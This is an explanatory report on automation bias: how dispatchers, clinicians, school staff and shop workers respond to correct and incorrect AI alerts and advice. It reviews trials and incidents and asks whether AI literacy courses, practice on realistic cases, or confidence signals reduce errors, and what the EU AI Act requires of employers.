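Blomberg and colleagues think they should have given call-takers more education to make them comply with alerts more often. Training that simply encouraged compliance could send more ambulances to false alarms and make call-takers feel more reassured when no alert appears. It might be better to have them practise on recorded calls that include correct alerts, false alerts and cardiac arrests that the AI missed, so that they learn to ask another question after an alert and to keep listening when there isn't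 one.

### A Swedish trial with more willing dispatchers

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) searched for studies published from January 2021 to August 2026 and found only one other randomized trial. In that trial, dispatchers at two Swedish dispatch centres followed the AI's advice most of the time (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*).

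The trial covered 1,245 situations in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting and an ambulance became available. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients. In a random half of cases, the screen then marked the patient the AI rated most at risk. After discussing the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls, the dispatcher sent the ambulance. Spangler and colleagues counted the choice as correct if no other patient in the comparison turned out to have worse vital signs.

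Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the AI's advice and 62.5% without it, while random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time. They sent the ambulance to the patient the AI recommended in 80.9% of cases when they could see the recommendation and 54.0% when they could not. The median time from comparison to dispatch fell from 202 seconds to 96 with the advice.

The improvement in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations, partly so that it could go into a doctoral thesis. They warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could make the result non-significant. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high. Dispatchers may, for instance, have repeated some comparisons in the hope of getting the AI's advice.

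The marking was red when the AI was more confident and orange when it was less so. Dispatchers followed red advice 81.7% of the time and orange advice 80.3%, although the AI's choice was correct in 78.5% of red cases and 67.4% of orange ones. They seem not to have adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice, but doing so would have improved their accuracy little. Spangler and colleagues estimate that always following the AI would have produced 72.2% correct choices, compared with 71.8% if dispatchers had followed only the red advice and decided the orange cases themselves. This suggests that even the AI's less confident choices were about as good as the dispatchers' own.

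Overruling the AI did more harm than good on average. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases, compared with 72.2% if they had always followed the AI. That is a net loss of about 26 correct choices in the roughly 126 cases where they chose someone other than the person the AI recommended.

Several differences might explain why the Swedish dispatchers followed the AI more than the Copenhagen call-takers did. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice when they were ready to use it, whereas the Copenhagen alerts appeared while call-takers were talking to a frightened caller. The dispatchers also had to send the ambulance to somebody, so following the AI didn't mean sending an extra one. And they didn't receive hundreds of false alarms. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered most.

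### Information or a recommendation

If a prediction can overwhelm a nurse's judgement, designers might do better to show only the relevant information. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians from six American health systems. Participants listened to 12 simulated reports about injured children and decided whether each child needed treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, and participants had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended.

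For three of the children, participants had no AI support. For another three, a screen organized the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the same screen also recommended for or against each of the two treatments after the report ended. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

When AI gave both information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those without AI, a statistically significant improvement. When it gave information alone, the odds were 1.26 times those without AI, which was not a significant difference. The direct comparison between the two kinds of support was also not significant (p = 0.15), so these results do not establish that adding recommendations works better than giving information alone.

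Some of the apparent benefit may not have come from the recommendations. Among answers that participants settled on during the report, before any recommendation appeared, 64% were correct in cases that would end with a recommendation and 55% in cases with information alone, even though the screens were the same up to that point. Part of this gap arises because people who later changed a wrong answer were not counted in this group, but chance probably contributed too. Among answers settled after the report, the gap was smaller, at 68% to 65%.

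In about a third of cases, participants had moved on before the AI's recommendation appeared. Those who saw it rarely changed their minds. When their first answer was wrong and the AI recommended the right one, they corrected it in 15 cases and kept it in 51. When their first answer was right and the AI recommended a wrong one, they abandoned it in two cases and kept it in 29.

Despite the time pressure, these clinicians showed far more under-reliance than over-reliance. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with non-experts that may help explain this. People with less time stayed closer to the AI's prediction when they saw it first, but were less likely to change their own decision when they had made it first. Time pressure may therefore make people keep the first answer they have, which is the AI's in some jobs and their own in others. This would fit the Copenhagen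 trial, where call-takers had listened to the caller for more than a minute, on average, before the alert appeared.

Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations, but an emergency doctor found it useful when the AI disagreed, even if it was wrong, because it made them stop and think. A surgical resident worried that they would be more afraid to contradict the AI in a real emergency because they would assume its training reflected the best standards. Several participants also feared that overruling it could cause distrust within the team or legal trouble. The experiment was online and nobody was watching, so it may understate how often junior doctors would give in to the AI.

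### Experience and ear infections

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, compared 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors at different stages of a medical career. Participants saw 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and had to say whether the ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection, which may call for antibiotics. They then saw the same photographs in a different order, with diagnostic probabilities that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made up these probabilities, and the diagnosis with the highest listed probability was wrong for three of the photographs.

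Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. On the three photographs with wrong advice, it fell in every group.

| Clinical experience | Without AI | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

The most experienced doctors' accuracy fell by 20 percentage points when they saw wrong suggestions, slightly more than the students' did. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that the suggestions did not mislead these doctors, whose score on an index of automation bias was just below the level that indicates harm. The doctors did do better than the students in relative terms, losing about a third of their correct answers compared with half for the students. Much of their advantage came from already knowing more about ears.

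These participants were much readier to change their answers than the trauma clinicians were.

| | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Right answers kept after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma decisions (Mastrianni and colleagues) | 23% | 94% |
| Ear diagnoses (Hedman and colleagues) | 51% | 46% |

The trauma clinicians had usually decided before the recommendation appeared. In the ear study, participants diagnosed each photograph again with the AI's probabilities beside it, and they may not have remembered their earlier answer. Some changes were just inconsistency, since participants changed 9% of their correct answers even when the AI agreed with them. The three photographs with wrong advice were harder than the rest, so answers to them were probably less consistent.

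Everyone had 30 seconds per photograph, so the study can't show whether the time limit made wrong advice more persuasive. Hedman and colleagues conclude that students and doctors in training need more teaching and repeated practice in diagnosing ear conditions, which is training in the job itself rather than in AI. It should improve their first answers, but the most experienced group's results suggest that many would still abandon a right answer when the AI disagreed.

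## Staff and police responding to camera alerts

Nurses and emergency call-takers usually decide for themselves how to respond to an AI warning, but a camera alert often passes through several people. The person who confronts the suspect may never have seen what the software flagged. Mistakes happened at different steps in the following two cases. In Maryland, armed police handcuffed a student after gun-detection software flagged the snack bag in his hand. In London, supermarket staff using facial recognition threw out an innocent customer.

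Responses to camera alerts can go wrong in at least three ways. Someone may believe a false alert, a cancellation may not reach the person acting on the alert, or staff may apply a correct alert to the wrong person. Only the first involves following bad advice from the AI, so a course on AI errors may do little to prevent the other two.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The school's cameras were connected to Omnilert, software that searches video for objects resembling guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that a lawsuit by the students alleges the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%.

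Reviewers at the company that makes the software then looked at the image. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the image closely resembled a gun being held, so the reviewers verified it and forwarded it to the school system within seconds. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes what happened next.

| Time | What happened |
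|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrived |

The safety officials needed about two minutes to reach the right answer, but police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation. Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. The lawsuit alleges that they handcuffed and searched all four teenagers.

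Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the principal initially missed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation also came by text, and investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook it. The principal reported noticing it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who had already cleared the grounds.

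The principal had therefore looked at the evidence and, at some point, tried to consult the right people, but had not confirmed that the alert was still active. That check would have taken seconds, and the principal had 11 minutes between the cancellation and the report to the school's officer. The lawsuit alleges that the principal sent the officer a screenshot of the original footage, which would not have shown that the alert had been cancelled.

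The police department also had the information needed to stop the response, because its own representative had helped cancel the alert. But the precinct sent officers to what the school system called "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", a description that left out the doubt about the image. The inspector general warned that the school system loses control of an alert once police become involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

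### Testing for automation bias

Automation bias is most plausible among the company's reviewers, who saw an image the software had already flagged as a probable gun and agreed with the flag. But Matthews reports the inspector general's finding that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged.

The image may have been misleading. The company's spokesperson said it looked like a gun to most people, even those who knew it wasn't one, while Allen said it looked like a bag of chips. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of his hand, not to the bag alone. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several officers looked at the picture after the search and thought it looked more like a bag. By then they knew what Allen had been holding, so their opinion doesn't show what they would have seen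 beforehand. A fairer test would show the image, mixed in with ordinary footage, to reviewers who didn't know the software had flagged it.

The principal may also have trusted the software too much, but the cancellation would probably have settled the matter regardless. The officers had even less opportunity for automation bias. They responded to a colleague's report, and it isn't clear whether any of them had seen the picture before drawing their guns.

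The principal could have learned from an AI literacy course that these alerts rarely required police. Fewer than 1% of those forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 did. Because the company had already filtered out 96% of alerts, about 400 of every 10,000 objects the software flagged reached the school system, and fewer than four required police. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that some of them involved replica weapons or other objects worth inspecting, so the figure isn't the software's error rate.

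Knowing those odds might have made the principal wait for an answer from the safety office. The odds would not justify ignoring alerts, because a real alert, though rare, could mean a shooting. The principal needed a reliable way to find out what the reviewers had decided.

The software can also miss a gun. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville school is suing the company, alleging that its software failed to detect the attacker's handgun, though no court has established this. If staff took the lack of an alert as proof that nobody was armed, they could dismiss a student's warning, which would be an omission error.

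### Who receives an alert

When the school system introduced the software, it planned to send alerts to administrators, school police officers and the county police. April Lewis, who led its school safety office, explained that "seconds matter", according to WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023). Sending an alert to many people makes it more likely that someone is free to respond, but a cancellation then has to reach all of them. Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, ten of them in the police department.

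Only the safety office was supposed to decide whether to call the police. The school system now says the messages to principals are for awareness, but this may not have been clear at the time. Its spokesperson first told the *Banner* that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's officer, and later clarified that administrators were expected to work directly with central security staff. Investigators could not verify that principals had received the in-person training the school system described, because nobody supplied attendance logs. They found that the school system had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training.

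Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts from the same software only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs the team, told the *Banner* that "principals are not security experts" and that his district had had no false positives. That is his own account, and Baltimore County has many more students. Restricting alerts could delay the response if the security team is slow to notice a real gun. But it keeps principals from acting on alerts that the team has already cancelled.

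Baltimore County retrained all its administrators in November 2025, and its police department also took part in retraining. The school system told administrators to take concerns directly to senior officials and promised to add reminders about the software to its annual scenario-based safety training. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using the company's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The school system agreed to adopt the recommendations.

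Reminding principals that alerts are for awareness doesn't give them practice in responding to one. A drill could send a principal an alert and then cancel it while the principal was studying the picture. Another could leave the alert active, so that principals didn't learn to assume that every alert was a false alarm. Putting the word "cancelled" across the image in the app could make part of this training unnecessary.

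The school system still stood by the software in November 2026, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). In their lawsuit, the students ask a court to stop use of the software until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them.

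### The wrong customer at Sainsbury's

In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in Elephant and Castle, south London, ordered Warren Rajah to leave and took away his shopping. The shop used Facewatch, a system that compares customers' faces with a database of reported offenders and alerts staff to a match. Staff had mistaken Rajah for someone in the database, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender*.

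SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog post, gives the most detailed account of the encounter. Three staff members approached Rajah, and one looked back and forth between a phone and his face. She nodded to the others, and they told him to leave. The reports give no times, so it's unclear how rushed the staff were.

Sainsbury's apologised and blamed human error, telling Retail Gazette (*Facial recognition*) that the technology had worked and that staff had approached the wrong person. If so, staff misapplied a correct alert rather than following a wrong one. The sepsis alert that a nurse in Nevada refused to act on may likewise have been correct, even though the treatment was wrong for his patient.

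Facewatch said that Rajah wasn't in its database and that it had no alerts associated with him. His absence from the database doesn't rule out a technical error, since software can mistake a stranger for somebody on the list. The camera image that triggered the alert would help identify the error. If it showed another customer, staff approached the wrong person. If it showed Rajah, the software made a false match and staff failed to catch it. Facewatch may have compared that image with the photograph and passport copy Rajah sent to clear his name, but the companies' statements don't establish which error occurred.

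Facewatch claims to recognize offenders with 99.98% accuracy, according to Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error*. Whatever that figure measures, it can't include mistakes that staff make after a correct match. Incident records can also obscure whether staff or software made the mistake. OECD's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Shopper During Crime Prevention Rollout* (2026), an AI-generated entry that doesn't represent the organisation's official view, attributes the misidentification to the system. A researcher who relied on such entries would count staff errors as software failures.

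### Two more customers, two other possible errors

In August 2026, two employees at a Sainsbury's in East Dulwich refused to serve the comedian Matt Arnold and asked him to leave. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reports that Sainsbury's again blamed human error, gave him a £150 voucher and paused its facial-recognition cameras. According to Sostav.ru's *Британский магазин приостановил ИИ-распознавание лиц после обвинения покупателя в краже* (2026), the supermarket said an employee had mishandled a correct alert.

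Monitor's *Samodejno prepoznavanje obrazov kupca v veleblagovnici po krivem obtožilo tatvine* (2026), a Slovenian report, instead attributes the incident to a false match that staff followed blindly. On his way out, Arnold saw a large red circle beside his face on a screen. The circle suggests that the system had flagged him, but it might have marked any face the camera was tracking. If the Slovenian account is correct, this was a wrong output and a good candidate for automation bias, whereas the supermarket's account would make it another wrong application.

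A false accusation can also enter the system before a camera scans the customer. SmarterArticles reports that a B&M shop in Cardiff barred Byron Long in April 2025 for supposedly stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. Security footage showed that he had paid for his only purchase on that visit, a packet of cat treats. Facewatch again blamed human error. The system apparently recognized the right man, but the record about him was wrong. Comparing his face with the picture would only have made staff more confident. They needed to see the evidence for the accusation, which may be impossible when the customer is already at the door.

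### What shop staff would need to practise

If staff have confused two customers, the right remedy is to look more closely at the picture. The University of Adelaide's experiment showed that matching faces is difficult even in a laboratory, especially when time is short. Shop staff could practise telling similar-looking strangers apart, with feedback, using photographs that match the angles and lighting of their own cameras' images.

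The training should include alerts that correctly identify the person in front of staff, too. Otherwise staff might learn to let everyone go and lose whatever protection the system gives them from violent offenders. The training could also teach a second employee to compare the faces before hearing a colleague's verdict. In the blog's account of Rajah's removal, one of three employees compared the faces and the other two acted on her nod, so there may have been only one check.

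Sainsbury's promised staff training after such errors, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). The second removal came only about six months after the first, but this doesn't prove the training failed, because it isn't clear whether the East Dulwich employees had received it. The system had also spread from six London shops at the time of the first case to 55 shops by July, as Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026) reports. More shops mean more chances for a mistake, even if each employee becomes more careful. Sainsbury's reports that 90% of the people the system identifies do not return, but this figure doesn't measure how often staff approach the wrong person.

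Neither Sainsbury's nor Baltimore County appears to have published any measurement of whether its retraining works. These incidents show how failures happen but not how often, because wrongly accused people have good reason to contact a journalist, while an alert that staff handle properly rarely makes the news. To estimate how often staff accuse the wrong person, a shop would need to count every approach that followed an alert and review the footage.

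Waiting for another incident is a poor test of the training. In the software's first two years or so, one cancelled Baltimore County alert is publicly known to have led to an armed response. If such cases occurred at random at that rate and the retraining changed nothing, there would still be about a 60% chance of no such case in the next year. Unannounced drills would provide evidence much sooner. The school system could send principals test alerts, cancel some of them and record how many principals checked with the safety office before calling anyone else. It would warn the police in advance so that no officer responded.

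## Doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course

Researchers in Pakistan tested trained doctors by giving them AI advice that contained deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the randomized trial, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

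Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors for 22 doctors, and none did for the other 22. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which ran the trial, intended the errors to be subtle, clinically significant and detectable by a trained doctor.

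Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their first-choice diagnosis and sensible next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
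|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The second group's averages include three cases in which the advice was correct. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, and all six cases were equally hard, it would have scored about 62% on both measures in the three cases with errors. That is about 23 points below the first group in diagnostic score and 29 points below it in first-choice accuracy.

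About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The wrong advice can't have misled the rest, so first-choice accuracy presumably fell further among those who consulted it than in the group as a whole, by about 41 points.

The doctors were also under less time pressure than most frontline workers. They had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and could use their usual reference sources. Like the benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles, they did worse with wrong advice even though nobody was rushing them.

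### Both groups had taken the course

The trial indicates that doctors can still follow wrong advice after a substantial course. It can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. If the same errors would have lowered untrained doctors' scores by 25 points, the course prevented nearly half of the loss. If untrained doctors would also have lost 14 points, the course made no difference. If they would have lost only 10, it made matters worse, perhaps by making doctors too confident in their ability to spot errors.

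A trial of the course itself would randomly assign doctors to take it or not, then give both groups a mix of correct and incorrect AI advice. The trial would need correct advice too, because doctors taught to reject everything would do very well on a test containing only incorrect advice.

The gap between the two groups may also overstate the harm from following errors, because the doctors who received wrong advice missed the benefit of correct advice. An earlier trial suggests how much correct advice can help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested 58 doctors in Pakistan, who had also received AI training, on similar written cases. Those with a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points.

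That benefit is larger than the estimated 23-point fall in the cases with errors, so doctors who saw flawed advice may have done no worse than they would have without ChatGPT. The two trials' scores aren't directly comparable, because doctors with unaltered advice did much better in the later trial. But an employer deciding whether to provide the tool needs to know how doctors with flawed advice compare with doctors with no advice, and the 2025 trial didn't test that.

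The earlier trial also suggests under-reliance. The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. Despite their training, the doctors may have rejected some of its correct suggestions or asked it poor questions.

### Accuracy reminders and coloured lights

The Lahore researchers then randomly assigned 72 AI-trained doctors to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without two extra pieces of information (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). Both groups had six cases, and the advice in three of them contained deliberate errors.

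The first addition was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test cases, meant to keep doctors from expecting either perfection or nonsense. The second was a case-specific confidence signal. Three language models from different companies rated each recommendation, and doctors saw the average rating as both a number and a traffic light.

Under the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, the light is red if the average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but still under 100%, and green only if all three models are completely confident. If ChatGPT is usually right 90% of the time, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% give a red light because they average 85%. Ratings of 97%, 95% and 93% give an orange light because they average 95%. The standard warning that AI can make mistakes stays on the screen even when the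 light is green.

Qazi and colleagues report that doctors who saw the reminder and the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be very small or about as large as the harm in the first trial.

Doctors received the lights together with a reminder that ChatGPT is right 90% of the time, so the trial can't separate the two effects. The lights probably had the larger effect, because a red light shows a doctor which recommendation to check. The reminder is the same for every patient, so, like the content of a general course, it can't show a doctor which recommendation to doubt.

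The errors may also have been unusually easy for the lights to flag. The researchers had written them into the advice, so the models were rating mistakes that none of them had necessarily made. In ordinary use, the error would be ChatGPT's own. A model may rate its own mistake too highly, and other models trained on similar material may do the same. The signal would then be orange or green when the doctor most needed a warning.

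Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. In one of them, showing clinicians how certain the AI was improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when it was highly certain. The Swedish ambulance dispatchers made little use of similar colours, but even the less confident advice they received was fairly good. In Pakistan, half of the recommendations contained an error, so paying attention to the colours mattered more.

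All 72 doctors had some AI training, so this trial doesn't test a course either. The improvement came from information that only one group had on the screen. The lights might work just as well for people who have never taken a course, or only for people who have learned what a confidence rating means.

### Direct tests of general teaching

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) did compare people who had received AI literacy teaching with people who had not. The participants were 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Nineteen read a text, with screenshots of real mistakes, that explained how ChatGPT predicts words, what its limits are and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT.

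The students then worked on eight mathematical puzzles with no time limit. Each came with an answer from ChatGPT, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | General introduction | Literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but the rise in under-reliance was (p = 0.025). If the same changes occurred with a tool that is right 95% of the time, then in every 100 suggestions the text would prevent fewer than one wrong answer and lead people to reject about 17 more right ones. People might behave differently with a more accurate tool, so these figures are only illustrative.

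The experiment is too small to rule out that such a text can reduce over-reliance. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Students also spent an average of only four minutes on the literacy text, so the experiment provides little evidence about a 20-hour course.

The answer format may have exaggerated under-reliance. Students first said whether they would use ChatGPT's recommendation. If they declined, they chose from four other answers, which did not include ChatGPT's. A student who rejected a correct recommendation to solve the puzzle independently therefore could not give the right answer. In most jobs, someone who checks a suggestion and finds it correct can still use it.

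Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply made students wary of ChatGPT, because general wariness should also have led them to reject more wrong advice. But students did reject slightly more wrong advice, and the changes in how often they rejected right and wrong advice were measured too imprecisely to tell apart. A general increase in rejection would fit the data reasonably well. Students who took longer to decide also accepted less wrong advice and rejected more right advice.

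The students who read the literacy text did not report knowing significantly more about ChatGPT's limits than the others. They may already have known that it makes mistakes. If most workers also know this, a course that focuses on it will teach them little, and they still won't know which of the AI's suggestions are wrong.

Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute literacy text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which warning participants that a system performs worse on data unlike its training data significantly reduced over-reliance. The warning described a particular weakness that people could watch for, which may be why it worked better than a general account of AI's flaws.

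*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) examines how teaching people about machine learning affects their reliance on it. Even a specific warning is of little use to someone who knows when to doubt an answer but can't work out a better one. A new caseworker who learns that a chatbot struggles with deductions still needs to know the relevant rule or have time to look it up.

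The clearest recent success is a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who took the workshop with 40 who did not. The workshop explained how language models work and fail. Pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt.

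Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They accepted good prompts about as often as the other group (74.4% compared with 79.2%), which suggests they had become more selective and not just more suspicious. After accepting a poor prompt, they asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and wrote slightly better final answers.

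This is encouraging, but the classes weren't randomly assigned. The school's timetable determined which ones attended the workshop, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, which may have changed the mix of pupils. Improving a prompt is also a different skill from rejecting a wrong answer that looks complete. And a test two days later can't show whether pupils would keep the habit through months of mostly correct answers.

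The practical exercises may explain the workshop's success, though Clerc and colleagues didn't compare it with a lecture covering the same content. General hands-on training doesn't guarantee good results. The Lahore trials required doctors to have had training that included hands-on work with prompts and evaluating content, and the first group still did worse when the advice was wrong.

A pilot with second-year medical students combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot. The students didn't reliably distinguish when the AI's influence was helpful from when it was harmful, according to *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026).

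There is little direct evidence on practising clinicians. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which teaching clinicians about AI left their trust in it unchanged. In two others, knowledge of AI either had no effect on performance or harmed it. A good course might leave average trust unchanged by making clinicians trust right advice more and wrong advice less. But an unchanged average gives an employer no reason to expect fewer errors.

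Many course evaluations measure only what participants think of the course. In *Beyond the Black Box*, doctors training in internal medicine attended a 30-minute workshop on judging AI output. The share of respondents who were confident they could do this rose from 60.4% before the workshop to 79.5% after it, and the share concerned about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. The surveys were anonymous, and fewer doctors answered the second one, so the two groups of respondents may have differed. Nobody tested whether the doctors caught more errors. If their skill stayed the same, the extra confidence could be harmful, because people who think they can spot errors at a glance may see less need to look anything up.

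### The case for general courses

Advocates of AI literacy start from how language models present their answers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that users tend to mistake polished writing for reliable content. A single model can also handle so many tasks that people may assume it is competent at all of them. Someone who has seen a chatbot write an excellent letter has some reason to trust its account of a benefits rule, unless they have been taught that the two abilities don't always go together.

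On this view, workers will see no point in checking an AI's answer until they understand that a confident answer can be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues list conditions in which even skilled professionals may over-rely on AI, including limited education about where systems make errors and a lack of time to evaluate their output. A course can remedy the limited education but not the lack of time.

Some evidence supports the advocates of AI literacy training. Puppart and Aru cite a study in which clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment the AI recommended as those extremely familiar with it. But clinicians who know a lot about machine learning may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and agreeing with the AI is a mistake only when the AI is wrong.

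Training may also help people get more out of AI. The 58 trained doctors in Pakistan gained 27.5 points from using a language model, whereas physicians in the GPT-4 trial described earlier gained only two. The researchers in Pakistan conclude that their result underlines the need for AI education, but their trial can't establish this because the doctors without the model had received the same training. The comparison with the GPT-4 trial is suggestive, but the physicians in that trial scored 74% without AI, so they had less room to improve than the doctors in Pakistan, who scored about 43% without it.

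A general course can also serve an entire workforce, and it doesn't go out of date each time the employer changes software. Scenario-based training needs realistic cases from each job and someone to decide the right answers. A hospital with forty AI tools can't easily build exercises for all of them, but it can teach everyone that such tools make mistakes and whom to report them to.

These arguments are strongest for people who are new to AI and badly misjudge what it can do. They are weaker for people who know it makes mistakes but can't recognize them or don't have time to look for them. For example, the nursing students who were misled by a risk prediction had the patient's data on the same screen.

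### What European law asks of employers

Employers in the European Union have another reason to buy courses, because the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains three relevant duties. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it asks | Status in December 2026 |
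|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Organisations that supply AI or use it in their work | Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | Applies, in a weaker form than before |
| 14 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias | Does not yet apply |
| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Does not yet apply |

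Article 4 has the widest reach because it isn't limited to high-risk systems, so even a call centre that uses a drafting assistant has to comply. The original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Organisations had to consider what staff already knew, the setting in which they used AI and the people it would affect.

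Since 27 July 2026, employers must still take measures to support AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The 9am.works guide for freelancers also tells readers, "You do not have to prove an outcome." AI Campus, which offers AI courses itself, welcomed lawmakers' decision to keep the duty at all.

The same guide quotes the European Commission's updated advice that national authorities would start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026 and could impose penalties. Enforcement is more likely if an incident can be traced to a lack of training. Employers therefore have good reason to keep records of who attended a course, whether or not the course reduces errors.

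However, the law doesn't require lectures. In earlier guidance on Article 4, the European Commission warned that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient. It also suggested extra measures for high-risk systems, so that employees know how to handle them and reduce their risks. Practice on realistic cases in which the tool fails would fit that advice at least as well as a general course.

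Article 14 is the only one of the three that names automation bias. It requires the supplier of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. This duty concerns design and information, and it requires awareness of the bias but not proof that people resist it. The Lahore doctors had studied how to evaluate AI output critically, so they presumably knew it could be wrong.

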